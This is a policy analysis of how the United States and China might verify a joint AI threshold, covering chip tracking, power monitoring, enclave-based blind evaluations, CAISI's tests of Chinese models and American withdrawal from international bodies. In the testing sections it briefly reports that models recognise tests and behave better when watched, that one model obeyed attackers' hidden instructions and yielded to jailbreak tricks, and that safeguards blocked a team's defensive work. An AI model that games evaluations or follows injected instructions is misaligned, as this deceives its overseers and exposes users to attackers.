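To be useful, detection must also come early enough for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development in which one country starts six months ahead. If the country behind secretly carried on at full speed, it would at first need 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 19 months into the pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more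 than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth signing.

These figures rest on assumed values for each country's gains and losses, and Gan leaves out what each would lose by revealing secrets, which may be the largest loss. But Gan argues persuasively that a limit on training would need better monitoring each year just to stay equally credible.

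### What each method can observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing. Most methods help more with one job than the other.

| Method | Readiness | Secrets revealed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
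| Counting chips and finding data centres | Usable now | Few | Misses small or hidden sites |
| Monitoring energy use | Usable now for large sites, experimental for single chips | Few | Says little about what a site computes |
| Hardware that records computation | Roughly six to eight years away | Few, if it works as designed | Each side must trust the hardware |
| Inspection | Usable now | Many | Governments are likely to refuse it |
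| Testing through protected access | Pilot stage | Few | The developer chooses the model |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now | Depends on the person | Loyalty and fear of punishment |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, so analysts also search satellite images for the large cooling systems that data centres need. This works well for sites using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to spot, because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.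 Koopmanschap and Barten think a country that tried to hide its chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000.

Clusters small enough for satellites to miss could still exceed many compute thresholds. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in under ten months, in a building that satellites would probably miss. Some proposals would require detecting much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI advancing toward superhuman ability. It would require monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s, while the smallest groups that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger.

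Such a treaty would depend on countries declaring their existing chips honestly. New chips are easier to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. China's own chip factories would still have to let monitors in or stop production.

Electricity records can reveal a large site, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that even at a known data centre, total power use can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

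Measuring the current supplied to each chip might reveal undeclared AI training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its permitted work, then ran training and tried to disguise it. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings before acting on them. The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work. If an operator trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training and raise no alarm.

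Chips could record what they compute. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough chips. On that estimate, if work began now, enough chips would have meters between 2032 and 2034. Of the 20 hardware methods that Ansari assessed, those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature.

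Beijing would also have to trust that an American chip was reporting accurately on Chinese laboratories. Baker and colleagues therefore consider separate devices that would intercept the data passing between chips. Experts from both countries could examine a device before installation, and some versions would work with existing chips. Engineers still have to build suitable devices and find out whether a determined government could get around them.

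Inspectors could start sooner by counting chips, installing cameras and rerunning part of a declared training job to see whether it gave the declared result. But this would expose more secrets than almost any other method. Cai objects to intrusive audits, and the United States rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001, so neither country is likely to agree to such inspections soon. It would be easier to let inspectors confirm that a building full of chips is switched off, because that reveals very little.

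Whistleblowers could reveal violations without any new technology. A secret project using thousands of chips would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer might well keep quiet after what happened to Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about the coronavirus. Intelligence agencies will look for violations with or without an agreement, but they can rarely share their evidence with other countries.

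Most of these methods would do little for a biological threshold. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and do not promise to detect the development of small, specialised models, which could include some biological models. A biological threshold concerns what a model can do, so somebody has to test the model.

### Testing a model without seeing it

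Companies don't want to give outsiders their model weights, and evaluators don't want to show companies their questions, because a developer could train the model to pass. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that protected both the weights and the questions. It used a secure enclave, part of a computer that encrypts the data it is processing so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces a signed record of its software, which each side checks before sending anything.

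The evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. Google could not read the questions, and the evaluators could see only overall scores, not the model's weights. One set of questions came from Singapore's AI safety institute and covered harmful content in Singapore. The test was a large step forward from an earlier trial, which had used only GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of data.

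The protection fails if the chip's maker and the cloud company collude. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud service and owned the model, and Nvidia made the graphics chip. A Chinese evaluator using the same arrangement would have to trust that American companies were not colluding against China. An American evaluator would need similar trust in Chinese companies if the chips and data centre were Chinese.

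A protected test also provides no information about models the developer didn't submit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. That would help with unreleased models, but this kind of hardware is still years away.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional while working through it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass without being safe, and encryption does not prevent this.

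### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

American evaluators can test many Chinese models without the developer's permission. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions.

A Chinese evaluator can't privately measure the full abilities of the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if the evaluator got around the companies' restrictions on access in China, the companies would be able to see every question, and the safeguards would hide some of what the models could do. CAISI, by contrast, measures the abilities of closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

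Independent testing matters because its results can differ from developers' own. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), which used some tests that were not public, put it about eight months behind. By August 2026 CAISI had published five evaluations of Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The fifth, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

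| Published | Evaluator | Model | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, against 8% for American models; 12 times likelier to obey an attacker's hidden instructions |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Solved 40% of one set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
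| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Scored 44% on a private software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025; answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models; safeguards did not stop it from trying |

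These evaluations are useful evidence, but Beijing has reasons not to accept them as impartial. When CAISI published the first one, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The Just Security article, by a former State Department official, proposes using test results as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models. A Chinese developer could reasonably see an American test as the first step toward a ban. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also noted that CAISI's results showed the American lead widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady.

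Scores can vary even when the evaluators are fair. On the same hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own July assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with Britain. The evaluators may have changed the set-up or the scoring. With a threshold of 22%, the model would have been below the limit in one report and above it in the other.

Access to a model's weights may not be enough to fully verify that it respects a threshold either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If so, Chinese officials could raise the same concern about American models, which they have much less opportunity to examine.

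CAISI's experience supports the Chinese argument that a proper assessment requires access to the system. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the evaluators ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. But Washington is unlikely to grant Chinese evaluators similar access because of the dispute over distillation.

The difference between the countries is smaller for unreleased models. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, holding back the weights for two weeks. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed but said Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. A model in either country could therefore cross a threshold while only its developer could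 test it. If the developer then released the weights, outsiders would find out when it was too late to recall the model.

### Which thresholds need the least checking

Incident warnings need little verification because a government gains little by hiding most accidents. Hiding an accidental intrusion might avoid some embarrassment, but the victim may discover it anyway and would then be more suspicious. However, a government has a strong reason to hide an incident that would expose a secret programme.

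Synthesis screening also needs little verification, because it protects a country whatever the other one does. Either government could also place harmless test orders with the other country's exporters to see whether they notice them.

Checking compliance with a rule that requires safeguards on released models would take more work. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, and people can try to get round a closed model's safeguards through the public service. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer ran the required tests before release, or what a closed model could do without its safeguards.

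Limits on training or on internal models need the most verification, because the gain from cheating could be very large and the evidence would be inside data centres and companies. Governments would need to find hidden chips, monitor declared ones and confirm which models were trained on them.

Even perfect monitoring would only show that a country had followed the rule as written. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write better safety rules. Both governments could obey such a limit and still end up with a dangerous model.

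### Checks that need little trust

The two countries could begin by exchanging test methods, as MacCarthy and Schonander favour, without sharing their results. Evaluators could explain how they recruit testers, how long they let a model work and how they grade its answers. Neither country would have proof that the other used these methods, but each would know what the other's officials meant when they said a model had passed. The exchanges would have to continue because, as Singer points out, developers update models after release and users discover new abilities.

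Parallel tests on public models, the AI version of the 1988 calibration, would provide some proof. Each government could nominate one open-weight model from its own country, perhaps GLM-5.2 for China and OpenAI's gpt-oss for the United States. Evaluators would agree on the questions, scoring and computing budget, run the tests separately and exchange scores at the same time, so that neither side could adjust its figures to match. If their scores usually differed by three percentage points, negotiators would know to leave at least that much room around a threshold. The evaluators might reveal how skilled they are at drawing out a model's abilities, so it would be sensible to start with harmless questions.

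A third country could do some of the testing. Britain has the strongest record. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI found much the same. But Britain is an American ally, and UK AISI works closely with CAISI. According to Just Security, UK AISI had not published a separate assessment of any Chinese model before Kimi K3. China is also not in the ten-government network in which Britain and the United States share evaluation methods.

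Beijing might find Singapore easier to accept as an evaluator, and Singapore's institute has already tested a closed American model without seeing the weights. It could use the same method on an unreleased Chinese model and tell both governments only whether each model had passed. The evaluators would still have to trust that each developer had submitted its strongest model.

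## What has the American retreat from international bodies changed?

An international body could supply the neutral tester that the United States and China lack, but the United States has been leaving such bodies. Since January 2025 it has quit the World Health Organization (WHO), ordered its officials out of 66 other organisations and voted against a UN scientific panel on AI. It has also opened direct AI talks with China in that time. The retreat's effect on a joint threshold depends on what these bodies could have contributed, and most of them had little to do with AI.

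### What Washington has left or refused

President Trump began the withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice. In its fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the US health department blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence. The government stopped funding WHO, to which it had paid an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. It also recalled its staff from WHO offices and left WHO's committees and technical working groups.

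WHO disputes whether the United States met the conditions for leaving. When it joined in 1948, the country reserved the right to withdraw if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current year. It did not pay its dues for 2024 or 2025 and owes about $260 million, according to RNZ (2026). DW gives WHO's figure as more than $130 million, which may cover only one of the two years. The dispute makes little practical difference, since American funding has already stopped and American staff have left.

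In July 2025 the administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, under which countries report outbreaks. In a joint statement published by HHS, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio called the amendments a threat to American sovereignty and complained that they did too little about political influence and censorship at WHO, "most notably from China". The second complaint had some merit, because governments had left out a US-proposed deadline for assessing outbreaks, but rejecting the amendments did not restore it.

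Kennedy and Rubio said the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left WHO. By that reasoning, the original regulations presumably still bind it, including the rule on which outbreaks a country must report, though the rule's status is unclear. That rule is the closest thing the United States and China have to a shared notification threshold.

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered federal departments to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system, because they "no longer serve American interests", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise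 and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which countries report the weapons they import and export. It also includes the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which the United States helped to found in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The list does not include the Biological Weapons Convention or any body devoted to AI, but it could grow, because Trump wrote that he was still reviewing further findings.

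The administration has mostly declined to join new international efforts on AI. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China and dozens of other countries signed. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain thought the text was too weak on national security. The declaration set no thresholds, so signing it would not have created a common limit.

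A year later, the United States, which had backed the first International AI Safety Report, declined to back the second, according to its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China, Britain and the European Union backed it. The report makes no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026), but Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had suggested using its three categories of risk as a common vocabulary. American negotiators can still accept those categories, although their government chose not to endorse the report they come from.

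The UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in the same month by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia, Newsday reported. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". The United States had itself requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

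### Against global rules, in talks with China

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Between the two speeches, his government agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China.

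Trump's account of China's position was also doubtful. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of his Washington summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In Shenzhen, China's account of Trump's position contrasted with his own attack on global rules. Its foreign ministry recorded him calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" that same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

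American policy is more consistent than these remarks suggest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that international bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". Bessent later said he hoped to exchange "best practices" with China. The administration objects to an international authority with power over American companies, but it is willing to compare methods even with China, its main rival.

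A joint capability threshold would fit this policy poorly because it would restrict what American companies could do, even without an international body to enforce it. Trump has said he won't allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. A notification threshold would fit much better.

### The biological verification pledge

On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise, because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 and had avoided the subject since.

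Fluegel thought the speech was a real opportunity, even though no expert expects AI alone to solve the verification problem. Russia, which often obstructs the Convention's work, called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel suggested that diplomats appeal to Trump's interest in exporting American AI, for instance by offering poorer countries AI tools for preparing members' voluntary annual reports. But when he wrote this in December 2025, he already feared the opportunity was passing because the White House had done nothing more.

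*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, was more sceptical. According to the post, Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan. A rumour in Geneva held that Kennedy had pushed for the passage late in the drafting. The speech was also a poor way to invite China into a system that everyone could trust, because it blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", an allusion to the theory that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory.

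The United States followed up with a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI could help the Convention, such as flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and improving the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. His presence showed some interest, since the blog's writer could recall only three earlier visits by American officials of that rank in 29 years of meetings. But the delegation submitted no working paper explaining how the system would work.

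By August 2026 the pledge had had little visible effect on the negotiations. When members discussed verification, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The delegation also opposed letting non-members, such as the European Union, pay into a proposed fund for cooperation. But Iran and Russia, rather than the United States, had raised the most serious objections in recent sessions. By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. They are due to meet for the last time from 7 to 11 December.

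The pledge is therefore weak evidence of a change in American policy. It does suggest that Trump does not object in principle to international verification, at least when he can present it as an American invention.

### Who has moved in

China has founded its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but no major Western democracy. Xi had promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea the previous November. Trump had flown home after his own talks with Xi and missed that meeting, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

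The founding agreement commits the organisation to international cooperation and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The official summary in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions no thresholds, tests or inspections. This is unsurprising, since the organisation has to suit 29 governments, most of which have no frontier developers to regulate.

The UN created two bodies of its own through an August 2025 resolution, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 members serve until February 2029 and publish an assessment of the evidence every year, Minkara explains. Their first report informed the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in summer 2026, to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings'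 *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel could help show where a threshold belongs, but it has no power to set one.

France brought the subject to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. The speakers from outside government wanted rather different things:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a ban on AI-made biological weapons, common testing standards, ways for governments to verify each other's commitments and a global alert system.
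- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.
- Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned against leaving AI to a few companies and countries. He said the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so it had used an open Chinese model.

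Bengio's proposal would require a threshold, because regulators would have to specify which models need a licence. Delangue's experience shows the risk of setting one badly, since a safeguard that stops an attacker can also stop the victim. The session appears to have ended without a decision, and the United States could veto any resolution imposing a limit.

The European Union is the only one of the newcomers with a threshold in force. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, reduce their most serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, so American and Chinese developers that sell there already face the same threshold, although their governments never negotiated it. But it has the same weaknesses as every compute threshold, and it does not stop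 anyone from building a model.

| Body or rule | What it does | Threshold for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promotes cooperation among its members | None in the official summary of its founding agreement |
| UN scientific panel | Assesses existing research every year | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Gives governments a place to discuss AI rules | None so far |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises evidence for governments | None |
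| Security Council | Heard proposals in September 2026 | None, though licensing would need one |
| EU AI Act | Regulates models on the European market | 10^25 operations, which triggers extra duties |

### Has Washington given up machinery that a threshold needs?

The United States has lost almost no technical capacity on AI itself by retreating from international bodies. None of the bodies it left appears to have been testing AI models, defining dangerous capabilities or checking whether countries kept their promises about those capabilities. CAISI still evaluates models and shares testing methods with Britain and other partners.

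In biology, by contrast, the United States has given up real capacity. If someone used AI to make and release a pathogen, the first sign would probably be sick people, quite possibly in another country. American experts have left the WHO groups that would discuss such cases, and officials concede that they have not yet worked out how to replace lost access to other countries' data, according to DW. WHO has also lost money and staff. It said in a 2026 statement that the withdrawal makes the world "less safe". WHO has an interest in saying so because it wants its largest donor back, but the $680 million a year it has lost could pay for a lot of disease control.

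The administration plans to replace this work with direct arrangements between countries, according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). These may work well with allies, but they have worked badly with China, as the dispute over bird-flu samples showed. WHO membership did not solve that problem either, since the United States still belonged at the time. The United States had also lost some of its capacity, including most of its disease-control staff in China, long before the withdrawal.

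This loss would make it harder for the two governments to learn whether they had set a capability threshold for biology at the right level. They could still write one, since that depends mainly on tests of models. But evidence that people were using AI to cause outbreaks would have to come from investigations of real cases, and the two countries no longer both belong to the organisation most likely to hear of those cases first.

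### Is it easier to deal with China alone?

Large international negotiations are slow. In December 2025, Russia blocked the agenda of the Biological Weapons Convention's annual meeting, so delegates met for one day instead of three. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 ended without a commitment to binding rules, even though the United States took part, and activists accused both Russia and the United States of weakening the result, according to WFTV. By comparison, the United States and China announced their incident channel within days of the first public American proposal.

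This is a good argument for talking to China directly, but a country can do that without leaving other bodies. Membership didn't stop earlier presidents from making bilateral agreements. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, while the United States belonged to WHO and took part in UN discussions of AI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their limit on nuclear tests while both belonged to the UN.

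According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators claim that Washington sought AI talks because it was alarmed by China's new partnerships with 28 countries. The dates don't support this, since Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up the talks, two months before the other 28 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai. The truce in the trade war and fear of what new models could do are more likely explanations.

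The retreat may have made a narrow agreement with Beijing easier, though this is hard to test. A president who has publicly attacked "globalist" rules can perhaps sign one without his supporters accusing him of surrendering American sovereignty. But the official reasons for leaving WHO include a pandemic "originating in Wuhan, China", which gives Chinese officials another reason to be defensive about biology.

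A small dispute in August 2026 suggests how separate the biological weapons negotiations in Geneva are from the US-China dialogue on AI. The American delegation in Geneva asked to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University drafted with an international network of science academies. The guidelines are one of the few products of US-China cooperation on biosecurity. China had already given up the word "endorse" and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Trump and Xi still announced their AI dialogue five weeks later, and it has not obviously made the Americans more accommodating in Geneva.

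### Has Beijing taken over the agenda?

The United States has lost influence over what international bodies discuss. In 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Two years later France chaired the council's meeting on AI, and the White House sent Kratsios to argue against a global regulator. Even close allies didn't follow Washington's lead in the 117 to 2 vote on the scientific panel.

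If China had picked up that influence, its organisation should be attracting American allies and its definitions of danger should be appearing in international texts. There are some signs of the second. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which is very close to China's complaint about American chip controls. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also welcomed the organisation, calling it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

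But no major American ally has joined the retreat, and others have filled much of the gap. A Canadian co-chairs the UN panel that the secretary-general's advisers recommended, and the European Union set the only threshold in force. China has not proposed a threshold of its own at the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which most governments could support without changing anything. Xiao noted that the United States shaped much of the agenda in the bilateral talks.

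Technical standards could change this. Xi called in July for shared rules and standards for AI, and an organisation with 29 members would be a natural place to write them. If it adopted a Chinese test for dangerous biological capabilities, customers in Indonesia or Kazakhstan might ask American companies for their results, and American evaluators would have had no say in the questions. In the biological weapons talks, where decisions need consensus, the United States could at least hold up wording it disliked. It can't do that in WHO any more, or in an organisation it never joined.

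The United States and China could also cooperate through the G20, since both are members. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Britain could use the presidency to propose a common test.
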